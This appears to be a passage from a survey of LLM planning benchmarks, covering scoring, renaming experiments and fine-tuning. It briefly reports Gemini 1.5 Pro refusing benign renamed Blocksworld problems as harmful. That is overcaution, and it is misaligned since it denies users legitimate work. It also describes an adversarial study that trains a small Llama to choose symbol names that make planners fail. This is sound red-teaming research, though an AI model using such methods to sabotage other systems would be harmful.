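The choice of examples mattered a lot for Gemini 1.5 Pro on small problems but made hardly any difference on large ones. Each test set has about 300 problems, so the model's four scores in the last column correspond to between about 21 and 34 solved problems, a range that chance could easily explain. Examples can show a model which actions exist, but with four or five packages it also has to keep track of where everything is.

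Some measures of a problem's size predict the amount of work much better than others. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) compared simple measures of size with the length of the shortest plan, using 164 Logistics problems that a basic search program could solve within a fixed budget. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the problems in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The number of objects had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with plan length. The number of unmet goals, which in Logistics is the number of packages not yet in place, had a correlation of 0.97.

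Counting misplaced packages doesn't require a planner, so any study could report accuracy this way. In Blocksworld, the same count reached only 0.76, presumably because one misplaced block can require moving several others.

### If every step can go wrong

The effect of plan length on the pass rate, mentioned in the previous section, follows a simple formula if errors are independent. When a model gets each step right with probability q, a plan of n steps is valid with probability

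P(valid) = q^n

A model that gets each step right independently with probability q = 0.99 would complete 82% of 20-step plans and 67% of 40-step plans. If every problem took 20 steps, GPT-4's 14% success rate would correspond to q = 0.906 and o1-preview's 94% to q = 0.997. A gain of about nine percentage points in per-step accuracy would therefore be enough to raise the success rate from 14% to 94%.

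The formula is a useful warning against reading too much into a sudden jump in scores, but real results often differ from it. In the tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger problems have about 2.7 times as many packages on average (four instead of one and a half), so their plans should have roughly 2.7 times as many steps. With one small example, the model scored 35.3% on small problems, so the formula predicts 0.353^2.7, or about 6%, on large ones, close to the actual 9.0%. With one large example, it scored 57.6% on small problems, so the formula predicts about 23% on large ones, but the actual score was 7.0%.

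The discrepancy is even larger in Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues report that o1-preview solved 97.8% of problems that needed 2 to 16 steps. If harder problems took five times as many steps, the formula would give 0.978^5, or 89%. On 110 problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. Evidently q itself falls as problems grow, because a larger problem has more objects to confuse and more facts to track, which makes each step harder.

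If errors are more likely in early steps than in later ones, as Bohnet and colleagues suggest, accuracy falls more slowly with plan length than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets the first step wrong in 30% of problems because it misreads them, but makes an error in only 0.1% of later steps. It would complete 69% of 20-step plans and 67% of 40-step plans. Fitting a constant q to the 20-step score would predict 47% at 40 steps.

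Reasoning models cause another departure, because they can draft a plan, notice a mistake and fix it before answering. If a model makes an error at a fraction e of steps and catches a fraction c of those errors, then

q = 1 − e(1 − c)

A model that makes errors on 5% of steps (e = 5%) and never checks its work completes 36% of 20-step plans. If it catches and fixes nine in ten errors, its per-step accuracy q rises to 0.995 and it completes 90%. It still makes as many errors while drafting, so its score now depends largely on how well it checks.

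This may help explain the very long plans that recent models produce. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem in Miconic, a domain about elevators. If each step had a q = 0.99 chance of being correct, the chance of a valid plan this long would be about one in 35 million. A 50% chance would require fewer than one uncorrected error in 2,000 steps. This was the longest of many plans, so it overstates the model's usual reliability, and elevator plans are repetitive, but a constant error rate of 1% is still far too high to explain this result.

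The formula also leaves out plans that follow every rule but don't reach the goal, because they have no wrong step to count. A model that tends to leave packages undelivered will do worse as the number of packages grows, even if it never breaks a rule.

### Settings that change a score

Reasoning before answering usually helps, although the gain varies. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains other than Logistics. Two of the models came in versions with and without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 54 problems without it and 59 with it, while its average time rose from 29 to 113 seconds. Gemini 2 Flash solved 22 without it and 33 with it, while its average time rose only from 15 to 22 seconds.

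The wording of a prompt can change how much a model reasons. When Wang and colleagues asked o1 to reason step by step, its Logistics score rose from 163 to 205 of the 285 problems, and its average time rose from 97 to 182 seconds. With the same request, GPT-4o improved from 28 to 44, but the smaller reasoning model o1-mini fell from 65 to 60.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared six prompting strategies with four models. Success varied more between models than between strategies. The more elaborate strategies, which have a model criticize its own draft or explore several partial plans, used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain.

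Tools can change what the test measures. Wang and colleagues also asked each model to write a Python program for solving Logistics problems, and ran each program on the whole set. The programs by o1 and o1-mini each solved all 285 problems. GPT-4o's program solved 78 and ran out of time on the other 207 because it searched through too many useless actions. o1-mini solved only 65 problems when it wrote the plans directly, so it could write a correct search procedure that it couldn't reliably carry out in its own text. A score with code execution therefore measures how well a model programs a planner, and should be labelled that way when it appears beside a score for writing plans.

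Feedback from a validator also raises scores. On the 110 hard Blocksworld problems, o1-preview's score rose from 23.6% to 98.2% when it could try up to seven times and a validator reported its mistakes.

A limit on output can make a capable model fail. In some of the failures that Goebel and Zips recorded for the two Gemini models, the model reached its output limit before producing a plan. A Logistics action in PDDL takes perhaps 15 tokens, so a 500-step plan needs about 7,500 tokens, not counting any reasoning. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all of the 65,536 reasoning tokens it was allowed. Studies should report how many answers were cut off, because a higher limit might prevent those failures.

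### How many problems are enough

A test uses a sample of the problems that a generator could produce, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a score p on N independent problems, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way for o1-preview's 94% on 200 problems, about 5 for GPT-4's 14%, and about 10 for scores near 50% on 100 problems. Claude 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 56% and 57% on about 100 problems, so their results are statistically indistinguishable.

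Small test sets are a particular problem when researchers compare many settings. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had 40 solvable tasks, so each task was worth 2.5 percentage points. Two prompting strategies raised success by up to 20 points, or eight tasks, for three of the four models. None of these gains remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

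Comparing models with high scores also requires large samples, because the differences between them are small. A researcher would need to test each model on about 750 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that solves 94% and one that solves 97%. Giving both models the same problems can reduce this number. The comparison then depends only on the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, so problems that both solve add no noise.

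Even if a model solves 100 problems out of 100, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. That margin covers only the chance involved in sampling the problems. A faulty parser, a judge that makes mistakes or a set of problems that is too easy can each move a score by much more than 3 points.

### When every plan is valid

When models solve nearly every problem, they can still be compared by the length of their plans. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven recent models on puzzles in which numbered tiles slide into a blank space on a four-by-four board. Some boards had up to three blocked cells. The models had to write the shortest complete solution in a single answer, without tools.

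The main set had 320 boards whose shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Cheng and Ling could confirm these lengths without an optimal planner. They added up each tile's distance from its destination and kept only boards with a solution of exactly that many moves. No solution can be shorter than this sum, because a move brings at most one tile one cell closer. The method resembles counting the necessary loadings, drives and flights in Logistics.

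Each model attempted every board three times, for 960 answers. The last column gives the average number of moves beyond the minimum, counting only valid solutions.

| Model | Valid | Shortest possible | Extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0.0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0.0% | 28.4 |
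| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0.0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 never made an illegal move or missed the goal, even on a further set of boards that needed 50 or 60 moves. But they made far more unnecessary moves on this harder set, with averages of 71 for Astra, 80 for Fable 5 and 99 for Opus 5.5.

The average number of extra moves separates the top models more clearly than the share of shortest solutions. Astra and Fable 5 found the shortest solution about equally often, but the 95% intervals for their average extra moves don't overlap (8.1 to 8.5 for Astra and 9.4 to 9.9 for Fable 5). The share of shortest solutions is much less informative because it counts a solution with one extra move the same as one with 50.

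Plan length can also be misleading when failed attempts are excluded. Luna and Haiku used fewer extra moves than Sol and Sonnet, partly because the boards they solved were shorter. Cheng and Ling therefore also calculate a combined score, which is the minimum length divided by the actual length for a valid solution and zero for a failure. On this score, Luna (0.38) and Haiku (0.34) rank below Sol (0.47) and Sonnet (0.46).

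Results from the weaker models also test the per-step formula. On 10-move boards, 94% of Sol's legal plans reached the goal. The formula predicts 79% on 40-move boards, and the actual figure was 77%. For Luna, it predicts 53%, compared with an actual 42%. The three top models showed no decline.

These results don't show how short the same models' Logistics plans would be. A Logistics plan has less room for waste, because most of its actions are loadings and unloadings that every good plan needs. In the PlanBench problem with a 22-action shortest plan, delivering the packages one at a time takes 27 actions, which would score a respectable 0.81 on Cheng and Ling's measure. If the measure counted only drives and flights, the plan would have 11 actions to the shortest plan's 6 and score 0.55. The second score better reflects how well the plan combines deliveries.

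### What a plan costs

Valmeekam and colleagues report that the planner Fast Downward solved all 200 Logistics problems, taking 0.13 seconds per problem on average, while o1-preview averaged 84 seconds. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at practically no cost. Across the team's tests, o1-preview cost an average of $42.12 per 100 problems.

GPT-4 cost an average of $1.80 per 100 problems. If this average and o1-preview's both held for Logistics, a valid plan cost about 13 cents from GPT-4, despite its 14% success rate, and about 45 cents from o1-preview. But GPT-4 was cheaper only on the problems it could solve, and a user would have needed a validator to identify them.

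The gap in computing power is just as large for more recent models. In Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, each planner ran on one CPU core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

A planner is the better choice for a Logistics problem already written in PDDL. A language model has an advantage when the problem is in ordinary text, but it can write a program to find the plan instead of writing the plan itself. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this approach took 8 to 16 seconds per problem with o1-mini and o1, less time than either model needed to answer directly, and solved every problem. A model can also translate the text into PDDL and have a planner search for the plan.

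The cost of a model's answers limits how much researchers can test whether the model itself can plan. Valmeekam and colleagues spent more than $4,000 on the o1 models and skipped one o1-preview test because of the expense. At o1-preview's price, running the 750 problems needed to distinguish a score of 94% from one of 97% would cost about $316 for each prompt and setting.

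## What happens when every name is replaced

A model trained on text about trucks and airplanes may have learned how deliveries usually work before it is given a problem's rules. Researchers can remove this help by replacing every name in the problem with a random string or a misleading word and leaving the rest unchanged. If the score then falls, the model was relying on the names in some way. Researchers disagree about whether the model was recalling familiar patterns instead of reasoning, or whether the new names make the same reasoning harder.

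### How renaming works

In PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues use both random strings and misleading words as replacement names. The table illustrates each style with three steps from the two-city delivery plan in the first section, using names invented for this report.

| Ordinary names | Random strings | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| drive-truck t1 l1-0 l1-1 c1 | q8zt b71x f04r k92s z38n | sing river monday violin pepper |
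| load-truck p2 t1 l1-1 | m3vk d65g b71x k92s | melt lamp river violin |
| fly-airplane a0 l0-0 l1-0 | w5hd h27c j19p f04r | borrow cousin winter monday |

The predicates need new names as well. With random strings, the action for loading a truck could look like this:

```
(:action m3vk
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (g5wn ?x) (t2rb ?y) (v9cj ?z)
                     (s6dh ?y ?z) (s6dh ?x ?z))
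  :effect (and (not (s6dh ?x ?z)) (n4fp ?x ?y)))
```

The variables are renamed too, because ?p, ?t and ?l would hint at a package, a truck and a location. Nothing in the rule now suggests freight, but it is the same rule, with `s6dh` in place of `at` and `n4fp` in place of `in`.

Each name must have exactly one replacement, and no two names can share one. If f is such a renaming, then for any state s and action a,

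pre(a) ⊆ s exactly when f(pre(a)) ⊆ f(s)

The add and delete lists carry over in the same way, so every valid plan becomes a valid plan of the same length under the new names. A planner uses names only to tell symbols apart, so its search is the same as before. In the 2024 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Fast Downward solved every Logistics problem just as quickly after the renaming.

If the problems, prompt format and grading stay the same, a drop in a language model's score must come from replacing the names. Some experiments did not keep all three fixed.

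### From near zero to more than half

Early models lost almost all their accuracy when the names were replaced. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems, with one solved example in each prompt. It solved 34% with ordinary names, 4% with misleading words and 2% with random strings. Without the example, it solved 210 problems with ordinary names, one with misleading words and none with random strings. When the example tracked the state after every action, GPT-4 solved 36% with ordinary names and 9% with misleading words.

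Newer standard models did no better. The open model LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 376 of the 600 problems with ordinary names and 5 with misleading ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the misleading version because it classified the questions as harmful, so names can also cause failures unrelated to planning.

The reasoning model o1-preview was the first to keep a substantial part of its score. The table gives its results without solved examples.

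| Domain | Names | Problems | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | ordinary | 600 | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Blocksworld | misleading words | 600 | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Blocksworld | random strings | 600 | 37.3% | 111 seconds |
| Logistics | ordinary | 200 | 94% | 84 seconds |
| Logistics | random strings | 200 | 52% | 167 seconds |

Valmeekam and colleagues created the random strings for this test because o1-preview might have seen PlanBench's misleading words in training. The Logistics score fell by 42 points, or 84 problems, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

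The names may not account for all of it, however. For the random-string version of Blocksworld, the team also switched to a new prompt format that stated the rules in PDDL. They considered the two formats equivalent, but GPT-4 had solved 210 ordinary Blocksworld problems in English and only 106 in PDDL. The format made little difference on Logistics. The grading is also uncertain, because GPT-4o mini translated o1-preview's plans for the validator and may have handled random strings differently from familiar words.

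### Larger problems and newer models

Corrêa and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They replaced every action, predicate and object name in each of their 360 problems with random strings, but kept the same PDDL format and validator. Each model had one attempt per problem. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench.

The last two columns cover the 45 problems in Transport, the domain most like Logistics.

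| Solver | All problems, ordinary names | All problems, random strings | Share of score kept | Transport, ordinary names | Transport, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 100% | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% | 27 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% | 20 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% | 30 | 28 |
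| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% | 30 | 34 |

With random strings in place of names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than LAMA, and more than GPT-5 did with ordinary names. Two Gemini models solved three or four more of the 45 Transport problems than they had with ordinary names, but a gain that small could easily be chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain in Spanner, a domain about collecting tools to tighten nuts, is harder to dismiss. The model solved 31 of the 45 problems with the original names and 41 after the renaming. Random strings can't have made the rules clearer. Perhaps the model worked more carefully when the problem looked unfamiliar, or perhaps the gain was due to chance, given how many comparisons were made.

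Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 problems is harder to attribute to chance if few individual results changed. The domain totals require at least 18 losses and 4 gains. If those were the only changes, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If there were 44 losses and 30 gains, the net loss would be the same, but it could plausibly be due to chance. A study of renaming should therefore report the numbers of losses and gains as well as the two totals.

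The most recent comparison for Logistics itself is in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, which used PlanBench's misleading names. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.8% with the ordinary names and 97.5% with the misleading ones, while GPT-5.4 fell from 49.3% to 7.3%. The size of GPT-5.4's drop is uncertain because the grader was also a language model, and the new names could have confused it as well as the planner. However, the same grader accepted nearly all of Gemini's renamed plans, which such confusion doesn't explain.

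### Do the models retrieve or reason?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of PlanBench, and his colleagues have long argued that ordinary language models produce plans by approximate retrieval. On this view, a model adapts text from its training data that resembles the question, and its plans fail when new names remove the resemblance. As further evidence, the team's 2023 paper reports that InstructGPT-3 became less accurate on problems it had already solved when the example plan in the prompt was replaced with a different one. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the model relied mainly on pattern matching and had not built a model of the rules.

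In a 2024 paper, researchers put o1 in a different class, describing it as trained to be an "approximate reasoner". But it did worse when names were replaced and when problems were longer, so they called its performance "still far from robust".

The opposing argument is that renaming makes a problem harder to read as well as less familiar. A person planning with `m3vk` and `s6dh` would have to keep looking up what each string does, and would probably work more slowly and make more mistakes. Few people would conclude from those mistakes that the person couldn't reason. The human volunteers in the 2023 study worked only on ordinary Blocksworld, so it is unknown whether renaming would lower people's scores as much as it lowered o1-preview's.

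A model that can only recall plans by their wording should solve almost no problems when the words change. The results for GPT-4, LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4.1 fit this prediction well. But recalling familiar wording can't explain how o1-preview still solved 104 of 200 Logistics problems, or how Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems that were newly generated and renamed, and often very large.

A model might still recognize a domain after every name is replaced, and then recall how to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues found signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Sokoban, for instance, can be recognized from its grid and pushable boxes, whatever the boxes are called.

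The model lost 7 of 141 solved problems, about 5%, in the domains it didn't identify, and a net 7 of 104, about 7%, in the domains it did. If recognition explained the high score, the model should have lost much more in the domains it didn't identify, so recognition evidently wasn't necessary. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can follow a familiar routine without naming the domain it comes from, and its written reasoning may leave things out.

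Logistics would be fairly easy to recognize from its structure. Two of its actions move things, and the other four come in pairs that put one object into another and take it out again. A model that notices this can apply the truck, airplane, truck routine under any names. It would then be recalling a method, but it would first have to read the rules correctly to see that the method applied.

### How much could slips explain?

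By the per-step formula from the previous section, o1-preview's Logistics score on 20-step plans would fall from 94% to 52% if its error rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2% of steps. Each step contains four or five names, so one extra mistake in roughly every 135 names would cause that drop. A model's score can therefore fall by 42 points without any change in how it plans, though this doesn't show that o1-preview was miscopying names.

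The results of a gradual version of the experiment are consistent with this explanation. Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones. The open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 problems with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all. It never refused to answer. The additional failures came from badly formed or impossible actions, as one would expect from a model that loses track of which name belongs to which rule. But the retrieval account also predicts a gradual decline, because each replacement removes another familiar cue.

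GPT-4 and o1-preview scored higher when names were replaced with misleading words than with random strings. This would be expected if the models' only problem were reading the names, because ordinary words are easier to read and copy. The comparison is weaker for o1-preview because the format also changed and the model may have already seen the published words.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested the role of names more directly by training a small, three-billion-parameter version of Llama to choose the most harmful ones. It proposed complete sets of names and earned a reward when DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to solve a problem that used them, plus a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem could still be solved.

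In one of the resulting Blocksworld vocabularies, unstacking a block is called `wetcatsmines`, stacking one `glowingspork`, and picking one up `aegyptianzubruch`. The table shows the share of Blocksworld problems that four reasoning models solved without examples.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names from the untrained Llama | Names from the trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
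| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91% | 28% | 48% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 21% | 41% | 12% |

The four models score within a few points of each other with ordinary names but far apart when every name is replaced, so a model's score with ordinary names is a poor guide to its score without them. Random words lowered the scores of three of the four models more than names from an untrained Llama that had been asked to be deceptive did, possibly because Llama chose its names with the task in view and some of them still hinted at the original meaning.

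Longer names don't seem to be the main cause of failure. On a simple navigation task, the vocabularies that hurt the trained model most had names averaging 11 characters, while those that hurt it least averaged 16. The harmful vocabularies also made the text slightly more predictable to a language model, which counts against the idea that the names are simply too strange to read.

The replacement names may still be easy to confuse. Obadinma and Zhu print one Blocksworld problem that DeepSeek-R1 solved and one that it failed. In the solved problem, the blocks have distinct names such as `gonzomango` and `glovesnail`. In the failed one, two of the four blocks and one of the predicates have long names that begin with "improvisational". The model's reasoning expressed doubt about what the objects were, and its final plan began with an action it had already found to be impossible. Two examples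 can't establish a pattern, but the effect of confusable names would be easy to test separately.

The researchers also asked models to translate the names back into ordinary words and then solve the translated problem. On the navigation task, o4-mini recovered the meaning of 82% of the names, and its success rate rose from 60% to 98%. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 recovered 53% of the names, and its success rate rose from 33% to 55%. The models could often work out what the names meant, but didn't fully use those meanings when they had to plan at the same time.

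This result fits both explanations, because restoring the familiar words would help both a model that depends on familiar patterns and one that struggles with two tasks at once. Short labels such as A1 and B2 would help to separate the explanations, because they have no connection to trucks or blocks but are easy to read, copy and tell apart. If scores recovered with these labels, that would be evidence against the retrieval explanation.

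### Does longer reasoning make up for the names?

Reasoning models usually work longer on renamed problems. o1-preview's average time on a Logistics problem doubled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens. Gemini kept 94% of its score, so the extra reasoning may have made up for most of the loss of familiar names.

But longer reasoning isn't always enough. With the trained Llama's names, DeepSeek-R1's output on Blocksworld more than doubled in length, and it still solved only 33% of the problems. Its output contained fewer expressions of self-correction, such as "wait", on the problems it failed than on the ones it solved. With ordinary names, a plan that stacks a block the hand isn't holding looks odd at once. DeepSeek-R1 may have had more trouble detecting its mistakes when the names didn't make them obvious in this way.

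In one test, o1-preview wrongly labeled 11.5% of solvable Blocksworld problems impossible when the names were random strings, but it never did so with ordinary names. This error is different from failed retrieval or a mistake in a plan, and readers can't identify it in a study that reports only the pass rate.

A researcher could run the same model on both versions of each problem under several token limits to test whether longer reasoning keeps the score from falling when the names are replaced. If the gap between the two versions' scores shrank as the limit rose, the new names would mainly be increasing the amount of reasoning needed. If the gap stayed the same, the model would lack something that more reasoning can't provide.

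Models like GPT-4 solved very few tasks once the familiar words were replaced, as the retrieval account predicts. The best recent models can clearly plan with arbitrary symbols, but they still do worse than with familiar words, which could be due to extra slips, weaker recall or both.

### When the gap disappears

Gemini 3 Flash scored the same on both versions of Logistics. Equal scores are good evidence that a model doesn't need the ordinary names for problems of that size, but they don't show how it finds its plans. It may search through possible actions, or it may recognize the Logistics structure and apply the usual delivery routine.

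Models may also have become familiar with the renamed version. PlanBench's misleading words have been online for years, and a model can learn that a fixed set of odd words stands for trucks and packages. Drawing new random names for every problem prevents this. Gemini 3.1 Pro losing little on newly made strings is therefore stronger evidence than Gemini 3 Flash losing nothing on published words.

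A gap between ordinary and new names can also be hard to see on problems with short plans. If a model made errors in 0.15% of steps with ordinary names and in 0.25% with new ones, it would score 97% and 95% on 20-step plans, but 74% and 61% on 200-step plans. A tester who finds no gap on short plans should repeat the comparison on longer ones.

Renaming also leaves the rules unchanged. A model that has learned to plan well in Logistics under any set of names might still fail if trucks could carry only one package or had to return to the airport before their next trip.

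## What models trained on these problems have learned

Outside researchers can rarely see a commercial model's training text, so they can't tell how closely a correct plan resembles something in it. With fine-tuning, they can train an existing model further on planning examples they made themselves, then test it on problems that differ from those examples in a known way, such as having more packages. The model should cope with the change if it has learned the rules and a general way of making deliveries, but probably won't if it has only learned what certain plans look like.

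Most of the models in these experiments are small, so their failures don't show what the strongest current models can do.

### More packages than in training

Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemini 1.0 S, a small Google model, on Logistics problems with solutions written by a planner. One copy trained on problems with one or two packages and the other on problems with three to five. The last row of the table shows results for the same model without fine-tuning, but with 30 solved small problems in its prompt.

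| Training | Tested on 1–2 packages | Tested on 3–5 packages |
|---|---|---|
| problems with 1–2 packages | 99.8% | 10.8% |
| problems with 3–5 packages | 98.0% | 63.4% |
| none, 30 small examples in the prompt | 10.0% | 0.3% |

Fine-tuning on small problems made the model almost perfect at them, but the model solved only 54 of the 500 larger ones. More than half of the failed plans followed the rules but did not reach the goal, according to the error counts in the section on grading.

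Longer plans can't explain this drop. By the per-step formula from the section on scores, a model that solves 99.8% of the small problems should solve more than 99% of problems that need 2.7 times as many steps. The larger problems also don't require a new method, because delivering packages one at a time works for any number. The model evidently hadn't learned a delivery routine that it could repeat as often as needed. Its training plans may not have shown one clearly, since a planner often combines deliveries into shared trips.

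Some of the larger problems also required moving no more packages than the training problems did, because some of their packages started at their destinations. In worlds with two cities and two locations in each, about 31% of problems with three to five packages have at most two that need to move, if the three sizes are equally common. With four such cities, the share is about 14%. Both shares are above the model's 10.8% success rate, so it may have solved only problems that required no more work than those in training. Sorting the 54 solved problems by the number of packages that had to move would settle this.

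The same fact helps explain why the copy trained on larger problems did so well on small ones. Its training data included many problems where only one or two packages had to move, so the small problems were less new to it than their label suggests.

The package names may also have contributed. In the problems that Bohnet and colleagues print, package numbers start at p0. If the small training problems did the same, their plans mentioned only p0 and p1, so the model saw no examples of loading p2. A model trained on thousands of such plans might not learn that p2 works like p1. Randomly numbering the packages in the small training problems would remove this difficulty without adding any packages.

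PlanGPT's developers, who built the language model from scratch for planning, took a similar precaution. They gave the objects random names so that the model couldn't use the numbers in them as a cue. They trained a separate copy for each domain and used 70,000 generated problems. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) tested the model on problems from planning competitions. PlanGPT solved 43% of the Logistics problems, its lowest score in seven domains, while a fast greedy search with the planner Fast Downward solved all of them. When PlanGPT found a valid plan, the shortest plan from any of the methods compared was about 14% shorter on average. Random names therefore didn't make the model a reliable Logistics planner, although the competition problems may have differed from its training problems in more than size.

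Models sometimes transfer better to larger problems. In Blocksworld, a copy of Gemini 1.0 S trained on problems with three to seven blocks solved 82% of problems with eight or nine, compared with 93% for a copy trained on problems of that size. On problems with 8 to 20 blocks, the scores were 34% and 67%. The Blocksworld training data covered five sizes, which may have taught the model that the number of blocks can vary. Training problems with only one or two packages give much less evidence that the number of packages can vary.

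### Training a model to check each step

Gemini 1.0 S learned by imitating finished plans, which contain no impossible actions and don't explain why an action is allowed. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the rules more directly with a method called PDDL-Instruct.

The training has two phases. The first uses correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of which preconditions hold or fail at each step. In the second, the model writes its own plans, giving the full state before and after every action. The validator VAL checks these steps, and the training uses its verdicts to adjust the model. This cycle repeats up to 10 or 15 times.

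Part of the adjustment depends on how far the model's written state s is from the correct state s′:

d(s, s′) = |s \ s′| + |s′ \ s|

The distance counts the facts that appear in one state but not the other. If the model loads p2 into t1 and adds "p2 in t1" but doesn't delete "p2 at l1-1", the distance is 1. The training therefore penalizes a state-tracking mistake where it occurs, instead of only marking the whole plan as a failure.

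The table gives the share of 100 Logistics problems that each model solved. Rows with validator feedback use up to 15 rounds.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11% | 6% |
| explained plans only | 23% | 27% |
| detailed validator feedback only | 45% | 51% |
| both phases, with feedback of only "valid" or "invalid" | 72% | 69% |
| both phases, with detailed feedback | 79% | 78% |

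The rise from 11% to 79% for Llama-3 is far too large to be due to chance, and neither phase produces it alone. The seven-point advantage of detailed feedback, taken alone, could be due to chance, but detailed feedback did better in all 12 comparisons that Verma and colleagues made across two models, three domains and two limits on the number of rounds. The GPT-4 results are harder to interpret, because the method changes a model's weights and OpenAI had not released GPT-4's.

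The validator gave no feedback during the final test, so the model got these scores without its help. But the model wrote down every state as it went, so it could read a truck's location from its earlier output instead of working it out from all the earlier actions. This makes the task easier than writing only a list of actions.

Some of the explanations used in training may be wrong. In one printed example, the explanation correctly rejects a plan for building a tower with block a on b and b on c. It then recommends picking up a, stacking it on b, picking up b and stacking it on c. That plan also fails, because the hand can't pick up b while a is on top of it. Running the recommended plan through VAL would have caught the error.

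Verma and colleagues found that accuracy rose in Logistics, Blocksworld and a renamed version of Blocksworld, and they conclude that the method improves planning in a domain-general way. These gains don't establish that, because the model could have learned each domain separately. Showing general learning requires testing the model on a domain left out of training. They describe their test as covering unseen domains and problems, but their main results don't identify any domain left out of training.

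### Domains that the training left out

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on ten domains from the 2023 planning competition. These included two transport domains, Ferry and Transport, but not Logistics. The data set had 4,000 problems per domain, each with its domain file and a plan from a conventional planner.

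On new problems from the ten domains, the model wrote valid plans 82.9% of the time. It solved none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase (250 each). Briefcase also involves carrying objects from place to place, so one might expect training on Ferry and Transport to help.

The prompt included the new domain's rules, and the model seems to have applied them fairly well. Belcamino and colleagues report that its plans had correct syntax and broke relatively few preconditions. The failed plans tended to loop or wander without getting closer to the goal. Many of the failed Logistics plans in the test with extra packages also consisted of legal actions that didn't complete the deliveries. The model's ability to follow stated rules apparently carried over to new domains better than its ability to choose useful actions.

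Belcamino and colleagues also trained versions with new random names for every problem, with plans in a more compact format, and with rewards from VAL. The rewards were 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that did not reach the goal, and −0.1 for a plan that broke a precondition.

| Training | Average, ten domains | Transport | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Two unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
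| ordinary | 82.9% | 84% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| new names for every problem | 71.4% | 86% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| compact plans | 72.2% | 88% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| compact plans, then VAL rewards | 78.1% | 91% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

Belcamino and colleagues take the lower averages for new names and compact plans as evidence that the model depends on surface form. The results for individual domains support a narrower conclusion. Almost all of the loss with new names comes from Maintenance, and the average for the other nine domains fell by only about two points. The loss with compact plans comes from Blocksworld and, to a lesser extent, Floortile.

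Unstable training may explain some of these collapses. Under ordinary training, the Blocksworld score was 96% after one pass through the data, 50% after two and 90% after three. Each version was trained only once, so a single score of 4% could be a temporary drop.

The zero success rate on unseen domains is a more reliable result, because all four versions scored zero. With 500 failures in 500 attempts, the true success rate on similar problems from these two domains is very likely below 1%. But two domains are a small sample, and a larger model or one trained on hundreds of domains might do better.

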